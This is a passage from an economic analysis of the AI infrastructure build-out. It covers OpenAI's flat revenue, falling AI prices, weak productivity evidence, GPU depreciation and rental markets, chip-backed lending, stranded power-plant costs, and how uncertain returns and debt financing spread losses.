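OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. In October, OpenAI still expected to end the year at $70 billion or more, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

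Annualised revenue is a loose measure, because a company multiplies the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a day up to a full year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that OpenAI adds its income from current subscriptions to a forecast of how much customers will use its products over a year. The reported level may therefore be wrong, but the method alone does not easily explain two flat months after a quarter of 50% growth.

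The reports mostly blame the product. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and several early testers disliked it. 虎嗅 reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on release day that the model was very clever but that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use and work with. The model's ability and its sales moved in different directions, so progress on difficult tests is poor evidence about cash. Other parts of the business did well. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, advertising has grown from an annual rate of $2 billion to $3 billion, and OpenAI told Fortune that its enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter.

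If customers have moved to Anthropic or Google, total demand for computing may not have changed. But the lender to a data centre that OpenAI has promised to fill is still worse off, because OpenAI has less revenue to pay its rent.

OpenAI relies on investors much more than Anthropic does. 虎嗅 puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI took in about $10 billion. Landymore gives its latest quarterly operating loss as $13.5 billion. Assuming that both figures are for the same quarter:

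OpenAI: revenue 10, costs 10 + 13.5 = 23.5, share paid by customers ≈ 43%  
Anthropic: revenue 17, costs 17.5, share paid by customers ≈ 97%  
Together: revenue 27, costs 41, share paid by customers ≈ 66%

Investors' money therefore covered about a third of the two labs' costs, or would have if the labs had paid all of those costs in cash. If the same share applies to their computing bills, and the labs supply about 70% of the cloud companies' AI revenue, roughly a quarter of that revenue depends on investors continuing to pay. This estimate is crude, but it is far from implying either that AI demand is an illusion or that customers pay for everything.

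Investors are becoming harder to persuade. OpenAI has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. But a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last about three years, so it looks unlikely to halt its orders suddenly in 2027 just because it runs out of cash.

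### Falling prices and rising use

Revenue is price times quantity, and in AI both are changing very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell even faster, dropping in under 18 months from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

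If customers wanted only last year's abilities, they would have to buy 13 times as much each year for revenue to stand still. On Google's service for software developers, use rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) At that pace, use grows about fourfold in a year:

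1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8

If prices fell 13-fold, Google's revenue from the service would shrink by about 70% a year. Google Cloud's results show no sign of this, so customers must be paying much more per token than Epoch's figure implies.

Many customers move to a better model as soon as it appears. The old model gets cheap, but the new one costs about what the old one did when it was new, so the prices these customers pay fall slowly. Lower prices on new models and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, or 5% of its second-quarter sales. At that rate, prices would fall by about 20% over a year, far less than a 13-fold fall.

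Amazon's figures fall between the two. On Bedrock, its service for running AI models, the number of tokens grew nearly 17-fold in a year while spending by Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America, grew nearly sevenfold. If the large companies' use grew in line with everyone else's, the price they paid per token fell by about 60%:

7 / 17 ≈ 0.41 of the old price

The two figures cover different groups of customers, so the true fall in prices could be quite different. Still, spending on the service has clearly grown despite the lower prices.

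The builders, however, are paid for computing time, not tokens. If token use rises fourfold and each token takes a third as much computing, demand for computing rises by a third. If each token takes a tenth as much, as Meta hopes to achieve with Muse, demand falls by 60%. The outcome depends on how fast use grows, and on whether customers move to larger models and longer tasks as fast as engineers reduce the computing that existing ones need. So far customers have done so. If they stopped, the builders would sell fewer hours at lower rents, as the YuanMo expressway had less traffic at lower tolls, and revenue would fall by more than either change alone would cause.

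Falling prices also put pressure on the labs, which have to pay for their computing no matter how much they charge customers. Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years. A business that can choose among several nearly equal models has no reason to pay much more than the running cost of the cheapest one. That would be good for AI's users, and perhaps for Amazon, which sells all of these models. But a lab with $895 billion of commitments needs its customers to pay well above running costs.

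### Do the customers earn anything from it?

A business will keep paying for AI only if it gains from it or expects to soon. Studies of particular jobs have found gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most.

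Whole companies have found it much harder to show a return. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from a project at the MIT Media Lab, that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. Newspapers quoted the figure widely, but it deserves little weight because the report relied on interviews at about 50 organisations, a survey of about 150 managers and a review of public announcements, and judged projects by their short-term effect on profit. McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, found in its much larger survey *The state of AI in 2025* that 39% of respondents attributed some of their company's operating profit to AI, and most of those put the share under 5%.

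Better data lead to a similar conclusion. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that AI could help with and matched their answers to payroll records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The study found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

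These studies cover tools from 2023 to early 2026, and most of the Danish evidence comes from chatbots that could do much less than current models. Large companies have since increased their spending on Bedrock nearly sevenfold, which suggests they expect to learn something from it. But firms can also spend out of fear of falling behind, and a manager's budget for experiments usually lasts only a year or two. Surveys from 2027 will be better evidence of whether the returns are arriving.

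American productivity figures show no clear surge either. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is near the bottom of its range over the past two years. Productivity grew about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and nearly 3% a year in the decade after 1995, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet. Furman calls the signs of a gain from AI "debatable and not large".

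The difference between 2.1% and 1.5% is still worth a lot of money. Nonfarm businesses produce about three quarters of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion:

0.6% × 25 trillion ≈ $150 billion a year

Even if AI caused all of the productivity gain, one year's gain would be smaller than the $214 billion that one year's building has to earn. American businesses don't have to supply the whole sum, since foreign customers buy AI too, and households use it in ways that output per hour does not measure. AI companies can also take revenue from other firms without making the economy more productive, for example when a business replaces a software subscription with a chatbot. Still, the comparison suggests that productivity will have to grow noticeably faster before customers can easily afford what the builders need to charge.

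The gains from AI could still come after a slow start. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites the economist Paul David's finding that American factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit the motors. Companies may need years to do the same with AI. If so, chips bought in 2025 will have stopped earning money by then, even if the reorganised companies want many new ones.

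### A real shortage, or demand that investors pay for?

The builders say they cannot open data centres fast enough to serve their customers. Amazon is selling new capacity almost as fast as it installs it and has agreed some very large contracts that run into 2029. Running models for users, known as inference, supplies "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, according to Jassy. This matters because labs often pay for training years before it brings in any money, while inference usually means that somebody is using the product, though not always paying for it. Microsoft also reassured investors in October with cash flow well above what they expected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

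Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who has long called AI a bubble, accepts that capacity sells out at once but argues that the buyers are mostly OpenAI and Anthropic, which account for 70% to 80% of AI revenue and demand for computing. The two companies had received more than $217 billion in nine months, most of it from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. In his view, this is circular financing, in which the builders largely fund the rent on their own machines, and only two or three companies are queuing for capacity.

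Zitron also estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion of the chips Nvidia has sold since 2022 are sitting unused in warehouses or in data centres that don't yet have electricity. At the early 2026 rate of sales, that would be roughly three to four quarters' worth. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate, reported in the Financial Times, that more than half of the GPU servers sold between 2026 and 2028 might have nowhere to be plugged in.

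Both accounts can be right. A shortage of power keeps working capacity low, so the cloud companies can sell all of it, while chips they bought too early age in storage. The shortage would be real, but the return would be poor, since in the $100 billion example a year of waiting raises the revenue needed from $29 billion to $36 billion. It could also end badly if a lot of new power arrived within a year or so, because the waiting chips would all come into use at about the same time.

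Zitron's argument about investors' money is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. He published in September, a month before Anthropic's filing showed that its customers were covering nearly all its costs. The large companies' spending on Bedrock also shows that demand reaches beyond the two labs, though Amazon has not said how many dollars the sevenfold rise represents, and some of those companies are paying for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

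The price of computing at short notice would help to settle the matter, because it is higher than the price on a five-year contract when machines are scarce and lower when there is a glut. Anthropic pays significantly more for its short-term computing, which suggests that machines were scarce in the third quarter. But Jurien Timmer of the investment firm Fidelity said in September that rents for two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and A100, were flat or falling. Rents for the newest chips would be more informative, but Zitron doubts that many of those are available to rent.

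No cloud company publishes how much of its backlog comes from customers that could pay for it out of their own revenue. The best substitute is the share of the AI labs' costs that their customers cover. If that share rises from about two thirds towards 100% while the labs keep buying more computing, customers have taken over from investors in funding the labs. If it rises only because the labs have cut their orders, a good part of the demand depended on investors' money.

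OpenAI may provide an early test of whether the shortage of computing capacity is real. Its revenue has fallen well short of the plan it relied on when ordering capacity, so it may want less than it has promised to take. If it gives some up and a hospital group, a bank or another lab rents it within weeks at a similar price, the shortage is real. If the machines sit idle or rent only at a steep discount, then money from OpenAI's investors had been keeping the price up.

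## What would be left if demand fell short?

If AI demand fell short, the most durable remains would be buildings and power supplies, and in some places ordinary electricity customers could end up paying for the power supplies. About two thirds of the money in an AI data centre goes into racks of computers. Roads, railway embankments and buried fibre could go unused for years and still be valuable when customers came, but computers lose their value much sooner. The chips usually keep working for seven years or more, but their rent tends to fall as newer ones arrive, so a chip that sits idle when new misses the years when it could earn the most.

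### Burry's charge

The longer a company assumes its chips will last, the less depreciation it records each year and the more profit it reports, though its cash is the same.

In 2020 the large technology companies mostly assumed that servers lasted three or four years. Microsoft moved to six years in 2022 and Alphabet in 2023. Meta adopted five and a half years at the start of 2025 and expected this to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon moved to six years in 2024 but returned some servers to five years a year later, citing the faster pace of progress in AI.

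Michael Burry, an investor who made his name by betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks companies are depreciating their AI chips over too many years. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*). Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, so Burry expects the old ones to lose their earning power well before the accounts assume. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

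If Burry is right about the lives, that estimate is now too low, because he made it in late 2025 and the companies have since raised their spending plans. Suppose 60% of the roughly $730 billion that the four largest spenders plan for 2026 goes on chips and servers:

Over six years: 438 / 6 = $73 billion a year  
Over three years: 438 / 3 = $146 billion a year

One year's purchases alone would then create a $73 billion gap in each full year. But "fraud" is too strong, because the companies publish the asset lives they use and anyone can redo the calculation with different ones.

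### Working chips and profitable chips

Few chips break permanently. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta counted 220 stoppages caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. That is about nine a year for every hundred chips, and McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, gives 9% as the yearly failure rate. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, replies that most of these faults need only a restart. At an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced just six of 1,056 chips over the periods he cites, less than 1% a year. GPUs in France's Jean Zay supercomputer run heavy workloads for five to six years and then move to lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

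Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, but the typical chip may leave a data centre much sooner. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of second-hand GPUs, puts the usual stay at about three years, in line with warranties.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answers Burry by saying that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) argues that this only partly answers the criticism, because a working chip does not prove that the accounts are right or that buying it was worthwhile.

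A chip can keep working and still earn its owner less than expected, because rents can fall. The table's second-hand prices come from Cao and colleagues and its rents from Zeoli, except for the latest H100 rent, which comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Nvidia chip | Price new | Used price, March 2026 | Early hourly rent | Hourly rent, autumn 2026 |
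|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2018) | $10,000 | $60 | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | $4.10 | $1.02–1.58 |
| H100 (2022) | About $32,000 in 2024 | $18,500 | Over $8 in 2023 | $2.74 |

The A100's rent has fallen by about 18% a year, yet it still earns around three times the $0.40 an hour that it costs to run. Its owner has every reason to keep it switched on. But its later earnings are smaller as well as more heavily discounted. If a chip's earnings fell by 18% a year, their present value at a discount rate of 10% would be:

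Eight years of falling earnings ≈ 3.2 times the first year's earnings  
Four years of steady earnings ≈ 3.2 times the first year's earnings

So a chip that works for eight years can be worth no more than one that earns a steady income for four and then fails. This is quite different from Burry's position, but it also means an eight-year-old chip in full use is weak evidence for a six-year depreciation schedule.

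Returns also depend heavily on the year of purchase. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He assumes it will earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. At a 10% discount rate, its benefit-cost ratio (BCR) is 1.9 over six years and 1.4 over three. The same chip bought a year later at the same price would have missed the 2023 shortage, and its BCR would be 1.5 over six years but only 0.9 over three.

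American accounting rules delay the reporting of this kind of loss. Rajgopal explains that a company writes equipment down only if the undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to generate is less than the equipment's book value. Suppose chips with a book value of $20,000 will bring in $7,000 a year for three more years. The total is $21,000, so the company records no loss, even though the present value at a 10% discount rate is only about $17,400. If expected income then fell to $6,500 a year, the total would be $19,500, and the company would have to write the chips down to their market price all at once.

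### Rents in 2026

For most of 2026 the market went against Burry. In early September the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, because companies that could not get newer chips took older ones (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report). Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from a firm that sells rental data, reports that A100 rents rose 20% between March and September. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, even though owners listed 13% more of them. Measures of rent differ, though, and in mid-October the median advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53, against $2.74 in actual deals.

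Rents for newer chips began to fall late in the autumn. Parekh, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, had cut its price for small clusters of the Blackwell generation from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic has also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

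A few weeks of falling prices do not yet amount to a glut. Even $5 is above the $4.56 Ornn recorded for the H200 in early September, and rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were up 48% since late August. On another measure, B200 rents rose 4.7% in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But much of the strength in rents for old chips came from a shortage of new ones, and Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, arrives in volume in 2027.

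Ornn's estimates for long contracts suggest that the newest chips will lose rental value faster than the A100 is losing it now. A five-year contract for an A100 costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, but a five-year contract for a B200 costs 54% as much. This implies that renting a B200 in years four and five will cost less than a third of today's price. These prices are informed guesses by Ornn's analysts, not actual offers.

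### If chips pay for only three years

The earlier break-even calculation, for $60 billion of chips and $40 billion of buildings and power equipment, assumed that chips earn steadily for five years. With three years:

Chips: 60 / (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³) = 60 / 2.49 ≈ $24.1 billion a year  
Buildings and power ≈ $4.7 billion a year  
Total ≈ $28.8 billion, up from $20.5 billion

| Years that chips earn | Needed each year after running costs | Revenue needed if running costs take 30% | Yearly spending to replace the chips |
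|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $18.5 billion | $26 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 | $20.5 billion | $29 billion | $12 billion |
| 4 | $23.6 billion | $34 billion | $15 billion |
| 3 | $28.8 billion | $41 billion | $20 billion |

If the chips have a three-year life, the four companies' 2026 spending would require about $300 billion of new revenue a year instead of $214 billion. Four years seems the fairest single assumption given how rents have fallen, and it would put the figure at about $246 billion.

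The last column shows what an owner must spend just to keep the same number of working chips. New chips do more for the same money, so an owner could replace the old chips' output for less. But competitors could do the same and would pass some of the saving on to customers. Carpinelli and colleagues think the worry about profitability may be overstated because chips pay back their cost so quickly, but they take the effect on cash more seriously. Frequent replacement would hold down free cash flow even if demand for AI stayed high permanently.

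### How quickly would a glut clear?

Short lives have one advantage. The earlier capacity example, in which a fifth of capacity wore out every year, needed only about two years to work off its surplus. That example was probably too optimistic, because most of the AI chips now in use are young. Zeoli calculates that in a fleet growing by 50% a year, 61% of the chips are two years old or less. If their owners stopped buying altogether, the shares retiring in the next three years would be:

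Six-year chips: 5%, 7% and 11%, or 23% in total  
Three-year chips: 21%, 32% and 47%, or the whole fleet

A surplus of a fifth would clear in one year if chips lasted three years, but in almost three years if they lasted six. Longer chip lives would therefore improve returns, but they would also prolong a slump in building if demand fell short. Owners would keep using any chip that earned more than the $0.40 an hour it cost to run, which would hold down the rents other owners could charge.

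A slump would hurt reported profits as soon as companies slowed their building, even if no chip failed. Chips earn more when they are new, but companies spread their cost evenly over their useful lives, so depreciation takes a larger share of the cash they generate as the fleet ages. Zeoli estimates that this share is 31% for a fleet growing by 50% a year and 40% once growth stops.

### Loans against ageing chips

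Lenders usually want to be repaid before the chips are fully depreciated. Zeoli puts the typical GPU-backed loan at three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract, though at least one CoreWeave loan runs about two years past its contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, found that CoreWeave's lenders allow a six-year life for the chips but count on no resale value at the end.

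The $80 million loan described earlier is secured on a $100 million cluster and repaid over five years at 10%. Whether the chips are worth enough to cover the debt depends on how fast their price falls.

| $ million, after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt left | 67 | 52 | 37 | 19 |
| Chips' value, falling 25% a year | 75 | 56 | 42 | 32 |
| Chips' value, falling 40% a year | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 |

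Used A100 prices fell by about 27% a year and V100 prices by 48% a year, averaged over the chips' whole lives, according to figures from Cao and colleagues. Prices fall fastest in the later years, which helps a lender who exits early. The H100 lost roughly 42% of its value between 2024 and March 2026, so a loan secured on H100s would have been just about covered.

The resale price of one chip is not much help in valuing 50,000. If xAI, the AI lab now owned by SpaceX, defaults, its lenders can take over its cluster near Memphis and rent it out. McNulty points out that the cluster's worth depends on the engineers who know how to run it, and they could leave. CoreWeave cannot sell its servers under the terms of its loans. That makes a rush of forced sales less likely while borrowers keep paying, but it also stops an owner from selling idle machines to raise cash.

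These questions matter more as the sums grow. In August Nvidia announced outline agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). Banks and investors seem to value the chips below Nvidia's estimate, as Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported in October.

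### What else could use the sites?

Carpinelli and colleagues priced a rack at $4.5 million, with land and building making up 8% of the cost, electrical systems 12% and cooling 8%. The French supercomputing centre expects its power equipment to last 25 years and its cooling equipment 20.

The shell of an AI data centre could hold ordinary cloud servers, but they need much less power and cooling per rack, so the new owner would pay for power and cooling equipment it did not need. Using the shell as a warehouse would also be expensive. The grid connection is a better asset, since new factories and data centres can wait years for one. Some AI sites already use connections that were first used for something else. IREN, a neocloud, began as a bitcoin miner and switched its connections to AI when AI paid better. A remote two-gigawatt campus would be harder to fill, because few other businesses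 need that much power in one place.

Power stations and transmission lines are even less specialised. If demand from data centres fell short, utilities could use new gas plants to serve other customers or replace older plants. But they might have built more than those customers need, and somebody would still have to repay the cost.

### Who pays for idle power plants?

American utilities normally recover the cost of a power plant from all their customers over several decades. If a data centre leaves, the remaining customers share what it would have paid. Regulators have begun to require long contracts from the largest users.

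A data centre's power contract can end before the plants built to supply it are paid off. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulator let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, for about $3.2 billion, mainly to supply Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's power contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants usually run for 30 or more. If Entergy recovered the cost evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would remain at the end of the contract, or about $1,450 for each of its roughly 1.1 million Louisiana customers. Those customers, who did not choose the risk, would lose that money only if Meta left and nobody else needed the plants.

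Ohio went further to protect other customers. In July 2025 its regulator ordered new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A site that reserved 500 megawatts and used 100 would still pay for 425. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, so developers had apparently asked for far more power than they were willing to pay for. Virginia approved a similar rule for Dominion that November, with 14-year contracts from 2027. It covers 85% of reserved transmission and distribution capacity but only 60% of generation, so other customers are less protected from the cost of unused power stations than from the cost of unused lines. In both states, the protection depends on whether the company that signed the contract can pay.

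Electricity customers can also pay for a data centre's expected demand through the market, before anyone knows whether it will open. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the auction costs for the year from June 2025, or 63%, to existing and expected data centres. Households don't get their share back if the demand forecast proves too high. In January 2026 the White House and a group of governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would sign 15-year contracts for new plants, which would move more of the cost to those companies.

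### Can a bubble be useful?

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told a conference in Turin in October 2025 that AI was in an "industrial" bubble. He considered this kind much less harmful than a financial bubble because society keeps the inventions even when investors lose money. He gave the example of biotechnology in the 1990s, when many companies failed but some life-saving drugs survived.

The economist Carlota Perez set out a fuller version in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. In her account, a new technology first has an installation period, when speculators pay for far more infrastructure than anyone can use profitably. A crash follows, and then a long deployment period in which other businesses learn to use that infrastructure. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* draws on this idea to argue that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much capital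 at first. William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, adds that a bubble can fund experiments no careful investor would support, but does much less harm if shareholders bear the losses than if banks do.

AI meets Janeway's condition less well than it did in 2024, since builders have turned to debt, though much of that debt belongs to companies that could repay it from other businesses. The bigger difficulty is Perez's second period. Deployment takes time, and the infrastructure has to last until it comes. Suppose users for $100 billion of data centres turned up ten years late, about as late as traffic on the YuanMo expressway. The chips would be scrap. Buildings and power equipment with a 20-year life would be half used up:

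What remains ≈ 0.5 × 40 = $20 billion

A fifth of the money would have paid for assets that were still useful. The fibre laid before the telecoms bust, by contrast, was as good as new afterwards. If demand recovered within two or three years, far more of the AI hardware would still be useful, and its new owners could rent it out cheaply.

Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 used V100s and other second-hand parts, and for a year it ran language models with up to 70 billion parameters. A university could afford the cluster, which would cost about $22,000 at March 2026 prices, against $600,000 for a new system with eight B200s. But old chips use much more electricity for each word they produce, so the cluster makes sense only where power is cheap. A glut of power stations would help by lowering the price of electricity for buyers such as the university.

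Trained models cost almost nothing to store, and if a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can keep running it even if the developer fails. But models lose value quickly as better ones appear. American statisticians assume that software loses 33% to 55% of its value a year, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). At those rates, 9% to 30% of a model's value would remain after three years.

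Methods and skills may last longer than chips or models. Engineers have learned to train models more cheaply and keep large clusters running, and electricians have learned to wire sites that use as much power as a city. Chip factories and transformer plants would also remain and could sell to the next builder at lower prices. But workers who left the industry after a crash would take some of the knowledge with them.

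## What changes when nobody can forecast the returns?

Buyers of AI chips have only a few years to earn back the cost, so they need a good forecast of demand. Road planners can look at how many people used similar roads, but frontier AI has no close precedent, and its possible returns range from a heavy loss to a very large gain. Because the possible gain is so large, a project can be worth building even though it will probably lose money. If it fails, how far the losses spread depends mainly on who financed it.

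### Forecasting by comparison

Flyvbjerg, who co-wrote the study of Chinese roads and railways, has long argued that planners should start from similar past projects, measure how far the results differed from the forecasts, and assume their own will miss by about as much. He calls this reference-class forecasting. Half of the Chinese projects went more than 18.5% over budget, so a planner who expects a similar road to cost $1 billion should set aside $1.185 billion to have an even chance of staying within budget.

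The result depends on which projects count as similar. The table shows the BCR after the average cost overrun for each kind of project, assuming that planners expected benefits of 1.4 times the cost, as they typically did in China, and that the benefits arrive as forecast. The first four overruns come from Ansar and colleagues, and the last comes from a 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who studied 1,471 IT projects.

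| Kind of project | Average cost overrun | BCR, if planners expected 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Roads (China) | 27.5% | 1.10 |
| Railways (China) | 41.5% | 0.99 |
| Large dams | 96% | 0.71 |
| Nuclear power plants | 207% | 0.46 |
| IT projects | 27% | 1.10 |

An AI data centre is partly a construction project, partly a power project and partly an IT project. Even the average overrun for IT projects is misleading, because one IT project in six went about 200% over budget. An overrun that large would cut the benefit-cost ratio to 0.47.

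Costs are easier to forecast than revenue, because companies have already built many data centres. People usually estimate the revenue by comparing AI with earlier technologies that changed many industries. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* lists American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. Investment fell after all four, and recessions followed. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists periods of growth instead. American GDP per head rose 2.8-fold during the railway era of 1850 to 1910, and by half in the IT boom of 1995 to 2005. Railways and the technology of the 1990s appear on both lists, so the same technologies can suggest either a bust or a lasting gain.

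*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calls such comparisons "useful but dangerous", because AI has different suppliers and makes money differently. Forecasts of AI's effects also vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, while Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years.

### What the builders must believe

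Wachter and Wachter ask how much better AI would have to become for the spending to break even, which avoids having to choose a comparison. The five largest builders spent $155 billion in 2022, enough to maintain a capital stock of $620 billion if a quarter of it wears out each year. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, including their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027.

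In their model, a company wants capital in proportion to its productivity. If productivity in the AI sector rises M-fold, the spending must enlarge the stock M-fold and also replace what wears out over the four years:

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (M − 1) + 0.75M)  
M ≈ 2.7

The AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive for the investment to break even. If managers are spending sensibly, they must believe this will happen, but Wachter and Wachter accept that the managers may be wrong.

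They then allow a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest uncertainty and don't claim to have measured it. If neither jump comes, AI has still done everything the original investment needed, yet yearly investment settles at $441 billion, about 60% below the 2027 estimate. As in the earlier capacity example, building would fall sharply even though the forecast had been right.

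### A good project that will probably fail

Suppose a project costs 100. It pays 600 with a probability of 10%, 120 with a probability of 30%, and 40 with a probability of 60%. These are present values, so:

Expected value = 0.1 × 600 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.6 × 40 = 60 + 36 + 24 = 120

The expected benefit-cost ratio is 1.2, so the project is worth building, even though it loses 60 in six cases out of ten. It can therefore be right to build the project while thinking it will probably fail.

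Half of the expected value comes from the 10% chance of a huge gain. If that chance were 6% and the chance of failure four percentage points higher, the expected value would drop to about 98 and the project would not be worth building. Nobody can tell 6% from 10% by studying a handful of earlier technologies. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. In a survey that ended in February 2026, economists gave a 14% probability to the fastest of three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and even rapid progress would not guarantee profits for the companies that built the data centres.

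Venture capitalists, who fund start-ups, accept odds like these because they spread their money. An investor who backed 100 such projects, each of which succeeded or failed for its own reasons, would have only about an 11% chance of losing money overall. Ansar and colleagues found that only six of 66 Chinese transport projects were outright successes, and thought such risky payoffs suited venture capital better than governments. Spreading money across AI data centres would reduce the risk less, because a shortage of paying customers would hurt nearly all of them at once.

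### Shares or debt?

If shareholders pay the whole 100, they gain 20 on average. In the bad case they lose 60 and nobody else is owed anything.

Now suppose they borrow half. Lenders receive no more than the agreed repayment, however well the project does, and only 40 if it fails. To break even on a loan of 50, they need a promise of D, where:

0.4 × D + 0.6 × 40 = 50, so D = 65

Shareholders' expected receipts = 0.1 × (600 − 65) + 0.3 × (120 − 65) = 70

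The shareholders put in 50 and expect 70 back, so they still expect to gain 20. Borrowing has doubled their expected return from 20% to 40% without making the project better, and has passed some of the possible loss to the lenders. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of debt.

| Amount borrowed | Repayment lenders need | Chance they receive less than that | Shareholders' loss if the project pays 40 | Lenders' loss if it pays 40 |
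|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0% | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 65 | 60% | 50 | 10 |
| 80 | 200 | 90% | 20 | 40 |

The project can safely borrow only 40, because that is what it pays out if it fails. Beyond that, the repayment lenders need rises very quickly, and hardly anyone would knowingly make the loan in the last row.

The total loss is always 60, but a small loss for lenders can do more harm than a large one for shareholders. A lender with little capital of its own may cut its other lending by many times what it has lost, as the earlier bank example showed. Shareholders who lost 60 would be poorer and might spend less, but they would not have to call in loans.

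Lenders can also misjudge the odds. Suppose they put the probability of failure at 20% and of modest success at 70%. They would then lend 80 in return for a promised repayment of 90. At the true odds they would lose 20 on average, while the shareholders would gain 40 on an investment of 20. With lenders that optimistic, shareholders could profit even from projects that were not worth building.

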